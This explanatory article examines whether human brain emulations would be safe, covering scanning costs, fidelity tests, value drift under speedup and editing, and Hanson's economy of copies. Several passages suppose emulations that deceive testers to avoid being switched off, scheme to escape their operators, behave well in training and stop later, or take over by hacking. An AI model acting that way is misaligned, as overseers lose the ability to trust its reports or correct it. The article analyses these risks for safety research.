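# Would Human Brain Emulations Be Safe? Uploads as an AI Safety Strategy

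## What is a brain emulation, and why might it be safer than other AI?

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that copies one person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. It is also called an upload, or an "em" by the economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about an economy full of them. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. The idea matters to AI safety because researchers worry about software that surpasses human abilities without caring what happens to humans. They call an AI system aligned if it pursues aims that people would endorse. Engineers who build a mind from scratch have to find a way to give it good aims, while the hope is that a copied human would already have them.

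No human brain emulation exists yet, so almost all beliefs about how one would behave rest on argument. Existing experiments are on small animals such as worms, flies and fish. They help show whether emulation is possible, but provide almost no evidence about whether it would be safe.

### From a brain to a running program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a brain emulation as a model that produces the right outputs because it reproduces the brain's internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. A model that only gets the outputs right is a simulation. The report's example is a large language model trained on somebody's diary. It would write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would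 either have the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine how the writer's brain works. This difference matters a great deal for safety because no diary covers the situations people worry about (sudden power, no supervision, centuries of experience).

A program can be an emulation and still be a poor one. Its fidelity is how closely it matches the thought and behaviour of the person scanned, including over long periods.

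Making an emulation takes three steps: scan a brain, translate the scan into a working model, and run the model. The scan has to show how some 86 billion neurons connect through roughly 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, gives these figures and estimates that seeing single synapses requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres. No known instrument can achieve that inside a living head, so scanning destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph every one. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice to produce a wiring diagram, or connectome.

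A wiring diagram is not enough to run an emulation, because it shows which neurons touch but much less about how strongly each one responds or how the connections change with use. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that Randal Koene, founder of the emulation nonprofit Carboncopies, calls this gap the "translation challenge". The gap is wider over longer timescales. Physiologists have good equations for what a neuron does within milliseconds, but they understand far less about how synapses strengthen and weaken over hours, or how the wiring regrows over weeks, and most existing models leave these changes out. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories, so it could not do most of the work people would want from it.

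Running the model takes an enormous amount of memory because the computer has to hold the state of every synapse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors, chips that AI companies use by the thousand. The emulation would also need a real or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

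This approach, which uses a detailed map of brain structure, is called hi-fi emulation. The lo-fi alternative is to train a model on recordings of behaviour and brain activity, without such a map.

### Three claims in one

"Emulations would be aligned" sounds like a single claim. It contains three, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The first is that the emulation has the values of the person scanned. Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued at a 2024 workshop, in Rao's summary, that successful emulations should share the values of biological humans, so nobody would have to specify values at the start. This depends on how accurate the emulation is. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and lost sleep changes what they remember. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might be recognisable but altered in similar ways. Even an exact copy might come to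 care about different things over time, a process researchers call value drift.

Then somebody has to believe that those values are good enough to trust with great power. Better scanning doesn't help with this, because a perfect copy of a tyrant would still be a tyrant. Koene opened a 2019 workshop by raising the possibility that a lone bad actor, once uploaded, might become "a hegemonic god, of sorts", as *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) puts it. Uploading decent people also carries a risk, because we know of their decency only from lives of ordinary length, among neighbours who could object to what they did.

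Finally, the safety argument requires a whole population of emulations to keep serving human interests. Whoever controls an emulation can copy it as often as the hardware allows. Competition might then determine which copies multiply, and those may not be the kind ones.

Advocates tend to conflate these points. A table of risks and benefits in Rao's account lists solving alignment as a benefit of hi-fi emulation because "humans of high enough fidelity are aligned with humans". But fidelity only ensures that the copy matches the original. The argument also assumes that humans are aligned with each other, which human history does not support very well.

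### The case for getting emulations first

Anna Salamon made a more careful argument in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She began with why artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, is dangerous. Once one such system exists, its owners can copy it across all their hardware, run it faster as chips improve, get the copies to cooperate unusually easily, and have it improve its own design. Such a system could rearrange the world thoroughly, and most rearrangements would kill us. Designed minds might also have a much wider range of values than animals do, and she said that hitting an acceptable set would be like threading a needle.

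Her next premise is that emulations are "a relatively known quantity" because they have our values and would care about keeping people unharmed. She added "maybe" to that and showed a picture of marching soldiers, so she acknowledged doubt about human values from the start. But familiarity is useful even if people are not especially good. Governments and laboratories could work out many of the safety arrangements for minds more or less like ours before the technology arrived, while nobody can design safeguards in much detail for an alien mind that does not exist yet.

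Emulations could also be tested in ways that employees can't. An overseer could save a person's state, put the copy through a trial, reset it and try again with something changed, then place the copies that did well in narrow, carefully chosen roles. Salamon compared the result to the Panopticon, Foucault's image of a structure that makes its inmates predictable, and allowed that moral objections might rule it out. An overseer could learn a lot from repeated short trials about how a person responds to a brief temptation, but would need a trial lasting a subjective century to learn much about how the person changes over that time.

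The best-known part of the argument is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose several countries or companies are racing towards AGI, a situation in which each has a reason to skimp on safety. The United States, by Salamon's figure, was four years ahead of the next country to get a nuclear bomb. Give a similar lead to whoever first has emulations, and suppose there is enough hardware for a speedup, which means running them faster than biological brains. The time available for safety work, as the emulations experience it, is the lead multiplied by the speedup:

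4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

At 100 times it would be 400 years, still longer than modern science has had for most things.

The 4,000-year figure depends heavily on the speedup, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates at between one and five times human speed. The obstacle is coordinating the processors. A brain model advances in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond, and all the processors must finish a step and exchange results before any can begin the next. At ten times human speed, the calculation alone takes longer than the time available for each step. Beyond a hundred times, sending a single message across the network takes up all of that time. A fivefold speedup would turn a four-year lead into twenty years, which is useful but far short of 4,000. The estimate assumes present kinds of processors, while Salamon made her figure conditional on plentiful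 hardware, so the two do not strictly contradict each other, but the 4,000 years depends on an assumption about future computers.

Salamon saw another benefit in speedup: an experimental AI running on an ordinary computer would seem slow to a fast emulation, and so would be easier to watch. She did not dwell on the drawback, which is that experiments would seem slow too. At 1,000 times human speed, a month-long AI training run would feel to the researcher like more than eighty years, and researchers would get only four years of machine time for every four thousand years of thinking.

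She argued that emulation "is not a stable state", because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it sooner. Before then, people could modify emulations, or a single clan of copies could take over by economic means or by hacking. Competition might also erode the values that made emulations attractive in the first place. The stable outcomes she listed were extinction, totalitarianism, and an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) that is either controlled or uncontrolled. She asked whether passing through a world of emulations improves the odds of a good stable outcome, and thought it probably did. She was least sure whether anybody could make emulations come first, because the necessary research also speeds up brain-like AI.

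### The 2023 workshop

Interest in brain emulation revived because forecasters began to expect AGI sooner. On 22 and 23 May 2023, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technology, gathered thirty researchers near Oxford. Allison Duettmann, who runs the institute, chaired the meeting with Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap that is the starting point for most later work on emulation. The meeting's report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), describes emulation as a way to get software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". If such software came soon enough, it might reduce the risk from unaligned AGI.

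According to the organisers, the strategy is viable only if AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation a great deal, and doing so would not bring other risks or ethical problems. None of these conditions directly concerns whether an emulation would be aligned, which the organisers had assumed in their premise.

Most of the talks were about microscopes, computing power and neurons, but some of them bear on the premise. Barry Bentley reported that in the worm *C. elegans*, synapses account for only about 1 percent of the cases in which two neurons' activity is correlated. If signals outside the synapses matter as much in people, a perfect wiring diagram could still miss a good part of what makes somebody who they are. Participants voted to give development grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 to a survey of imaging methods, an attempt to specify the simplest set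 of neurons worth uploading, and a map of how brain-computer interfaces might help AI safety. None of the eight project proposals aimed to study whether an emulated person would keep their values after being sped up, copied or given power.

The closing notes are more cautious than the opening. They describe emulations as "potentially easier to align" than AGI, which implies that someone would still have to align them. The benefits listed include new ways for people to supervise AI systems, and emulations that themselves help solve the alignment problem. The risks include faster progress in other AI, failed uploads, security breaches that expose a mind's private contents, and mistreatment of any emulations that are conscious. The workshop did not settle whether emulations would be safe. Foresight Institute calls the whole discussion "exploratory and speculative", which seems fair.

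### Where the technology stands

There is at least some evidence on whether research can go much faster, nearly all of it from small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found working models of the worm *C. elegans* that reproduce particular behaviours inside a simulated body, and fruit fly models that predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. Larval zebrafish brains had been scanned whole, but the tracing was unfinished. Since then, fly research has advanced the most. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. It has more than 166,000 neurons and is the largest brain map to date. In March, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described a model of about 140,000 fly neurons linked to a virtual body. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops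 to groom off virtual dust, and eats. The model is less complete than it looks on video. Separately trained controllers do the walking, a handful of neurons steer them through links that the team set by hand, and learning and hormones are largely missing.

Very little of the data needed to emulate a human brain exists. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing individual cells, and in mammals physical limits may prevent this for a long time. Researchers would therefore have to infer what neurons do from how they look, an unsolved problem even in the worm, whose wiring has been known for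 about forty years. They also do not know which details matter. Candidates include glial cells, hormones and the chemicals that tune whole circuits. A Stanford group now plans a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model trained on five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about its feasibility and usefulness.

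Against that background, the cost estimate from the institute's next workshop looks optimistic. In May 2024, about sixty participants in Berkeley estimated that a hi-fi human emulation would take ten years and $2–4 billion. Rao calls these figures ballpark estimates, on which the participants did not fully agree. An older estimate for the much smaller mouse brain was higher. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for the mouse: $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Software has since taken over much of the correcting. But by the rough calculation in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would still cost around $100 billion at present prices. Even with a faster method that expands the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can read it,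 the scan alone would cost about $4 billion, and nobody has yet put together the combination of equipment that method needs.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". Even the workshop's own schedule would finish in 2034. By the 2023 meeting, Lisa Thiergart, an alignment researcher who spoke there, had cut her forecast for dangerous AI from ten years to five, or 2028.

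## Would an emulated person keep their values when sped up or modified?

A perfect emulation would start with the values of the person scanned, because the copy would include whatever makes that person care about things. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 essay, uses this to argue that a weaker mind could rely on a much stronger one to want the same things, which many people doubt. Its example is a scanned brain whose copy runs faster than the original. The two minds would differ greatly in power but agree about almost everything. The essay predicts that both would want to protect the same family and friends, prevent the same disasters and learn the answers to the same mathematical questions.

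This argument is hard to fault, but it shows only that one pair of minds could be aligned at the moment of copying, not how long that would last. The author is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, enough to want the original to stay alive. The author thinks a stronger claim, that an emulation could act almost entirely for the original's benefit even against its own interests, is roughly true of some people and false of others. Even where it is true, the author suspects that this devotion would usually fade to the weaker concern, or worse, unless somebody took steps to prevent it.

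### Same values, separate lives

Two people with identical values can still be enemies. If a woman wants to live in her own house with her own husband, an exact copy of her wants the same house and the same husband. Philosophers call such wants indexical, because what "my" refers to depends on who is speaking. The essayist admits to some, including a wish to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and would not be satisfied if somebody else solved them.

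If the original makes the copy work constantly for no reward, the copy might scheme to escape and take back the life it remembers as its own, because it values rest, freedom and fair treatment exactly as much as the original does. Better scanning would not help, since an accurate copy of someone who would never tolerate slavery would not tolerate it either. The author would not exploit a copy and doubts that, as a copy, they would plot against their original, but concedes that torture could turn almost any emulation against the person it came from.

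The first emulations would take orders from whichever company or government owned the hardware. They would probably have no living original to care about, because known scanning methods destroy the brain. The existence proof concerns a copy getting along with its original, but safety requires the copy to get along with everyone else. An unusually selfless person would be a better candidate for scanning, because less of what they want is about themselves. Treating emulations decently would also help, and is probably easier to arrange than selflessness.

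### Cruder copies

So far we have assumed a perfect copy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that the first copies would be perfect. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he accepts that a good enough process could preserve someone's beliefs, desires and personality, but he expects a cruder process to come first and produce "a distorted human-ish mind".

Cost is one reason to think he is right. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes how each gain in accuracy would cost builders more. Halving the time between steps of the simulation roughly doubles the computing required. Software that misses real connections between neurons could erase memories, and running it longer brings diminishing returns in finding the missing connections. Linssen and Koene imagine companies selling emulations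 in tiers, with the cheaper ones prone to mental disorders, perhaps including some that no biological brain has ever had. In that case, crude emulations would stay on the market as the budget option after the early prototype stage.

Operators would notice a badly broken emulation. The greater safety worry is one that reasons as well as the original person but has lost some of their sympathy for others, because that would be much harder to spot.

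Participants in the 2024 Berkeley workshop compared the two main ways of building an emulation, lo-fi and hi-fi. According to Rao, they thought a lo-fi human emulation, trained on recordings of behaviour and brain activity, would cost $1–2 billion and take seven years, making it cheaper and faster to build than a hi-fi one. (The lo-fi working group was less hopeful and allowed up to twenty years for a comprehensive human model.) Lo-fi emulations might therefore arrive in time to matter, and they would be easy to modify with the tools that AI developers already use. The drawbacks the participants listed were a lack of data and the difficulty of covering enough kinds of behaviour for the model to act correctly in unfamiliar situations. The hi-fi working group considered its own approach safer.

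The concern about an emulated person's values is whether they would hold up in unfamiliar situations, such as being in charge of a research programme for three hundred years. Nobody can record how a human volunteer behaves after that long.

Training on recordings could also produce a system cleverer than the person it imitates, one that plays the part well during training and stops later. The risk arises because lo-fi training usually rewards prediction, which is harder than imitation. A program can imitate a particular person by producing one thing they might plausibly do next, but to predict them it has to work out how likely each possible action is, which might mean running something like the person many times and counting the results. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an alien actress who has to predict what a human will do.

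*Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts this reasoning but suggests that engineers could get around the problem. They would give the model recordings from the person's brain, which make the next action easy to predict. As training went on, they would supply older and older recordings, so that the model had to work out what the brain would do in between. They would also train the model from scratch, because a large existing AI model might already be smarter than the person it is meant to imitate. The plan still needs a better theory of how trained models behave in new situations, especially models that keep learning.

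Hi-fi emulations may involve machine learning too. Linssen and Koene expect that builders may have to tune a hi-fi model before it can perform tasks, and tuning fills gaps in biological knowledge with whatever works. For example, because it is poorly understood how synapses change over hours, engineers could insert an artificial learning rule and adjust it until the emulation learned as fast as a person. Many rules other than the human one might pass that test, and it is far easier to measure whether an emulation is learning than whether it is learning as the original person would. The emulation might match the person for thirty seconds, while its behavior depends mostly on the copied wiring, then diverge over the following weeks as the artificial rule changes that wiring. Its abilities could improve during those weeks even as it became less human.

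### Testing for fidelity

Linssen and Koene want builders to measure fidelity with a large set of tests. Some would measure how often the simulated neurons fire, how synchronised their firing is, and how the network responds to a stimulus. If the simulation's time steps are too long, neurons start firing in unison when they shouldn't. Other tests would be psychological. The emulation would find its way through mazes, rotate shapes in its head, remember sequences of letters, and name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. It would also answer questions about its past and take tests of social understanding and helpfulness. The emulation should match the original person's results, not beat them, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic.

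They call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". They also recommend giving the first tests immediately after the upload, because losing a biological body might change someone's personality and goals no matter how accurate the copy is. Testing early would distinguish copying errors from the person's reaction to becoming software.

This is sensible, but the early test would be nearly useless for detecting slow change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small error in the learning rules lets an emulation keep 99.9 percent of its concern for strangers from one month to the next. After a year, about 98.8 percent remains:

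0.999^12 ≈ 0.988

No personality test is precise enough to pick up such a small difference, so the emulation would pass its first examination without deceiving anyone. After a century the figure is 30 percent, and after four centuries it is below 1 percent.

Repeating the tests would reveal a change that large, but not its cause. The original is dead, or has also grown older, so nobody knows how the person would have changed without the error. Testers could restart a copy saved on the day of the upload and compare the two. This would measure how much the emulation had changed, but not show whether a faithful copy would have changed in the same way. The emulation might also answer dishonestly. Psychologists build checks for exaggeration and inconsistency into their questionnaires, but they designed those checks for people with ordinary amounts of time to prepare. An emulation that had spent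 decades with the test, and expected its operators to switch it off for a wrong answer, would be much harder to test.

### A thousand times faster

Speeding up an emulated brain would leave its connections unchanged but transform the emulation's life. At 1,000 times human speed, an hour's wait for a human colleague's reply would last about 42 days for the emulation. The colleague's eight-hour sleep would last eleven months, and a weekend with the humans out of the office from Friday evening to Monday morning would last seven years.

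Few people would come through a large speedup unchanged. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which is optimistic about uploads, acknowledges that running one 10,000 times faster than its surroundings could drive it insane. At that speed, an hour's wait would feel like nearly fourteen months to the upload. The paper suggests that any competent plan would avoid this problem, but does not explain how.

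The operators could give a sped-up emulation company by running it more slowly. Hardware that can run one emulation at 1,000 times human speed could run ten at 100 times for about the same cost. An hour's wait would then feel like about four days to each emulation, and they could spend it together. Humans lived in small bands for most of their history, so ten people might be enough to keep each other sane. It is less clear that they would keep each other's values steady. A small group with little outside contact can develop strange beliefs, and each member may find them reasonable because the others do.

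The operators could also slow the emulation down or pause it whenever it needed to deal with humans. That would work, but they would lose 42 days of research for every hour it spent at human speed.

The more time an emulation has for research, the more time it has to change. To use all of Salamon's 4,000-year lead, an emulation would have to live through about fifty human lifetimes. At the more realistic fivefold speedup, the same calendar lead would be experienced as only twenty years, and most people get through a twenty-year career without becoming unrecognisable. The slower emulation is much easier to trust, but it has far less time to solve problems.

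### Changing the mind on purpose

Owners of an emulation would have strong reasons to improve it, and editing it would be simple. Linssen and Koene point out that software could replace every neuron of one type with a different version while the emulation was running, and could do this in one region of the brain at a time. It would be harder to know what such a change would do to the person.

Engineers could try to make an emulation more intelligent without understanding its brain. They would make many copies, alter each one slightly at random, give them all difficult problems, keep the copies that did best, and repeat. Breeders improved wheat this way long before anyone knew about genes. But this procedure selects only for test scores. An alteration might improve concentration by making the emulation less bothered by other people's distress, and it would be kept because it raised scores.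 Since nobody knows which features of the brain support intelligence and which support kindness, nobody could tell in advance which alterations were safe. Over many rounds, the side effects could change the emulation's character.

Attempts to improve emulations by altering them might fail. Brains are intricate, and if nearly all random alterations do damage, progress might be too slow to matter. But some people live fairly normal lives after surgeons remove half the brain, so brains can tolerate a great deal. This tolerance is not very reassuring, because brains evolved to withstand injury and ageing, not adjustments to one type of cell throughout the cortex. An emulation might keep functioning after changes that ruined its moral judgement.

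How bad the result would be depends on which values changed. If the emulation only came to care a bit more about knowledge and a bit less about beauty, the world it made might still be a good one. If it lost compassion but kept its taste for company and power, the emulation could be worse than a machine indifferent to people. There is no obvious reason why selection for intelligence would produce the first outcome rather than the second.

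The engineers could reduce the risk by leaving long gaps between rounds, so that the improved minds had time to work out how to protect their own values, or by stopping after a modest gain. Either policy works only if everybody with the technology adopts it, and a team that waits may lose to one that doesn't. The people running the procedure are also a concern. Most random alterations would be harmful, so anyone doing this work would have to be willing to create many damaged minds, and cautious or tender-hearted people might refuse.

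Another approach is to change an emulation's motives directly. Drugs already do this crudely in people, and an emulation could receive the digital equivalent. Experiments would be far better controlled than any drug trial, because researchers could treat one copy, leave an identical copy untreated, and target any part of the brain. In principle, someone could correct an emulation whose values had begun to drift, or make a decent person a little more patient before giving them power.

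Changing an emulation's motives precisely would be difficult. A drug can make someone calmer or more trusting, but making them care about strangers for a thousand years without impairing their judgement is much harder. The work also raises ethical problems, because research on an emulation's motives is research on a person. Conscientious laboratories would go slowly or refuse to do it, and might end up with emulations of superhuman intelligence before they had learned to check or adjust what those emulations wanted. Less scrupulous laboratories would learn to do this sooner, but they might also use the same techniques to make emulations obedient, and the safety of those emulations would then depend on whom they obeyed.

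A more cautious scheme would apply each enhancement to a few emulations first and have unenhanced colleagues examine them before anyone else received it. The enhanced emulations would be a small minority and would hold no important positions until they passed. This seems much better than enhancing everyone at once, but the examiners would be using tests that had only worked on minds like their own, and the enhanced emulations would be smarter and perhaps able to hide what had changed. Small steps and long trials would help, but would again slow progress.

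Modification also weakens one of the best arguments for emulations, Salamon's point that they are a relatively known quantity. People are familiar with ordinary human minds but have no experience of ones with redesigned neurons. A machine carefully designed to be understandable might respond to upgrades more predictably than an emulation would. Participants in the 2024 workshop saw a similar problem with enhancing biological humans. Rao's table of risks includes value drift, damage to mental health and unpredictable behaviour from brains unlike any that have existed before.

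### Growing very old

Even an exact, unmodified copy in good company would change, because it would learn from its experiences. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which examines whether advanced AI could fix values in place for very long periods, argues that digital error correction could almost certainly keep a stored set of values free of errors for millions of years. The same would be true of a saved brain scan. But error correction only prevents accidental changes, and a running emulation is meant to change as it forms memories. Resetting it to an earlier state would undo those changes, but would also erase whatever it had learned.

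Human lives provide some evidence about how much adults' values change over years and decades, but none about centuries. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 122 years, the longest human lifespan on record, in about 45 days. After that, there would be no human precedent for how it might change. The existing evidence also comes from people with families, neighbours and ageing bodies, all of which may help keep a person's character stable.

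One reader of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* was sure that their own values had changed within ten years, and concluded that a sped-up copy's values would soon diverge from theirs. The author replied that people usually endorse the ways in which their values change, and that adults are much more stable than children. The reader was unconvinced, because people judge their current values by those same values and so will approve of them. The reader thought the real test was whether the earlier self would approve of the later one, and could imagine a version of themselves, a few hundred years on, that they would find horrifying.

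Operators could test whether an emulation would approve of its later self by saving it on its first day, letting it live for two hundred years, and then starting the saved copy and introducing the two. This test is impossible with biological people. If the younger one was appalled, that would be a good reason to stop. Its approval would count for less, because the older one would have had two centuries to learn how to be persuasive.

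Researchers could also use emulations to measure how much values depend on circumstances. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects copies of the same emulation to diverge once running. If a dozen copies of one person lived for fifty years in very different surroundings and still cared about the same things, that would be better evidence of stability than any study of biological people could provide. At 1,000 times human speed the experiment would take less than three weeks, though the copies would live through a combined six hundred years.

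## What would happen when emulations are copied, compete and gain power?

Even if every emulation kept its values perfectly, the population might not. Suppose a city runs 1,000 emulations, of whom 990 insist on free evenings and ten would happily work through them. Employers prefer the ten, so they pay for more copies of them. If the workaholics double in number every month while the others hold steady, after ten months there are

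10 × 2^10 = 10,240

workaholics, who make up 91 percent of the city. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is real. Tests for value drift would find nothing wrong with any of these emulations, because nobody has changed their mind.

### Hanson's economy of copies

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) applies standard economics to a world with cheap emulations, competitive markets and little regulation. Suppose a good lawyer earns $100 an hour and the hardware to run a copy of her rents for $1 an hour. Each new copy pushes down the price of legal work, and copying stays profitable until the wage is close to $1. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the hardware cost by the time employers can choose among scans of 1,000 people and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that a fast-growing population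 ends up near subsistence.

An emulation of a mediocre lawyer would need as much hardware as an emulation of a brilliant one, so nearly everybody would rent the brilliant one. Robin Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and thinks about 1,000 clans would earn most of the wages. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said most emulations would be copies of "the best few hundred humans", meaning the best at their jobs. The workforce would then have those few hundred people's values, whatever they happened to be.

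Emulations would work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, with short-lived copies called spurs doing most of the work. An emulation would make a spur at the start of a workday, and the spur would end or retire once it finished its task, often after an hour. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. When wages barely cover the hardware, an emulation that refuses to make spurs can't compete, so most emulations would descend from people who see a spur's end as no worse than forgetting an afternoon. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* doubts that all spurs would accept this, since each is a fully aware person. But the review grants that a copy with only enough computer time for its task would have little opportunity to rebel.

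None of this would start until running an emulation is cheaper than hiring a person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one on present hardware would cost about $40,000 an hour, against $200 for a senior professional. That cost would have to fall 200-fold before an emulation running at normal human speed could compete with the professional on price. Hanson also assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, but AI has since advanced much faster than he assumed. An economy run mostly by emulations now looks unlikely, but the selection argument still applies wherever emulations have to earn enough to pay for their own copies.

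### Which values would spread?

Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* collects Hanson's predictions about values and adds others. Productive people today tend to be conscientious, cooperative and law-abiding, so emulations probably would be too. Most would have the minds of people around fifty, who support wars less than the young do. But emulations would also be poor, and Hanson expects poverty to push them towards the values of farming societies, which prize hierarchy and hard work over tolerance and are less bothered by violence against outsiders. Emulations who rarely suffered might care less about suffering in others. Emulations might also decide that clans matter morally and individual copies hardly do. Employers might eventually want to scan children, because children would adapt more easily. This would give an advantage to ruthless countries and to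 the children of psychopathic parents.

Oesterheld expects more regulation than Hanson does, and thinks these arguments should shift probabilities "by single percentage points at most". He also wanted to apply them to civilisations elsewhere in the universe, which makes them even less reliable. That much caution seems right for most of the list, which extrapolates from correlations among biological people and includes arguments that war would become both more and less likely. The prediction that emulations would accept short-lived copies is better supported, because it follows directly from what the copies cost.

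### What happens to biological humans

Hanson expects humans to lose their jobs quickly but keep their property. The economy would double every few weeks, so humans as a group would get rich fast even as their share of the total shrank. Anyone who owned nothing would have no way to earn a living, so he recommends that everybody acquire assets or insurance beforehand. Emulations would live in a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". The era might last only a year or two, and he does not know what would follow.

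Robin Hanson thinks emulations might treat humans the way we treat retirees, whom we rarely kill or rob. Emulations would retire too, after about a subjective century of work, which would give them some reason to protect people who live off their savings.

The economist Bryan Caplan was not reassured. On Econlib (2016) he pointed out that humans would be a rich, outnumbered minority contributing nothing to the economy, and that emulations would develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations. A small risk of conflict in each of those generations adds up to a very high risk in one human generation. At 1,000 times human speed, a 25-year generation passes in nine days, and forty pass in a year. If each carries a 1 percent risk of an attack on humans (another invented figure), the risk over one year is

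1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33 percent

At five times human speed, a generation takes five years and the yearly risk is only about 0.2 percent. So Caplan's argument, like Salamon's arithmetic about research time, depends mostly on the speedup.

Caplan expects employers to scan docile, robot-like people, whose emulations would leave humans in charge. This conflicts with the hope that emulations would be safe because they resemble us, since he thinks they would be safe only if they did not.

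### Competition without a stopping point

Hanson believes most emulations would be glad to exist, because productive people tend to be happy and virtual worlds can be very comfortable. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, is less confident that competition would leave anyone to enjoy such a life. If engineers learn to separate minds into modules and connect modules from different people, an emulation could stop doing its own arithmetic and rent a better module for it, then do the same for language, and finally for decisions about its own life. Emulations that kept doing all this themselves would be less efficient and lose business to the rest. Eventually there might be no whole minds left, and perhaps no consciousness, in which case nobody would benefit from the civilisation's wealth and activity.

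Even if the workers stayed conscious, the most competitive life might consist entirely of dull, repetitive work. Humour, love and games exist because they helped our ancestors, or at least did no harm. Bostrom doubts that they would survive as ways to advertise ability, as a good joke shows off a quick mind. Much display in nature, such as the peacock's tail, serves to attract mates, which copies don't need. And an auditor who could inspect a mind directly could judge its quality more efficiently than by its wit.

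The outsourcing story requires somebody to take minds apart and make the pieces work, but Hanson thinks brains are too complex for much useful reorganisation during the era he describes. He expects emulations to keep the main human capacities but lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting. In *On Value Drift* he adds that human culture can already produce a very wide range of values, so he does not see how machines make the problem much worse. He may be right that our distant descendants will appal us either way. But fast emulations could change that much in months rather than centuries, while the people who object are still alive. Bostrom argues that past progress gives us no good reason to assume this won't happen, though he doesn't predict that it will.

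Maria Avramidou's 2024 talk on value drift was more hopeful. In Rao's summary, she used evolutionary theory to ask which emulations selection would favor and how they would adapt, and concluded that the answer depends on an environment that people can shape. If the rules reward emulations for cooperating with humans, much as dog breeders did with wolves, cooperative emulations will multiply, and humans will benefit as a side effect.

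Bostrom reaches much the same conclusion. He thinks it would be hopeless to try to prevent ruthlessly competitive emulations from arising, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves without limit and give up leisure to do it. He would rather change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind we value.

But somebody would have to set those taxes. Hanson told Gizmodo that a minimum wage for emulations could put the places that adopted it at a disadvantage, and that businesspeople would be tempted to evade it with hidden copies of themselves. Bostrom argues more generally that a country that holds back its most competitive minds will fall behind one that doesn't, so only a singleton, a single decision-making body with control over the whole world, could keep such rules in place for long. His examples include a democratic world government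 and a stable alliance of leading powers, so a singleton need not be a dictatorship. Avramidou is right that people can shape the environment, but if Bostrom is also right, they would first need a degree of global coordination that has never existed.

### Save, test, run, reset

Shulman argues that emulations could make this coordination much easier. Operators would test copies of a saved emulation, as in Salamon's scheme, using psychological examinations, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. If the copies passed, operators would put as many copies of that saved state to work as the hardware could hold. After a short time, they would delete each worker and start a fresh copy from the same state. Each new worker, such as a guard, would have no memory of earlier shifts, so its loyalty would have no time to drift.

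The procedure would also be profitable. Operators could save an emulation at its most rested and alert and start every short task from that state, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold. They could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best pupils and delete the rest. All of this would work best with emulations who accept deletion. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he expects superorganisms to dominate any unregulated market.

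Candidates willing to accept deletion may not be rare. In one survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. People who reject that view might still accept deletion for a cause. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life.

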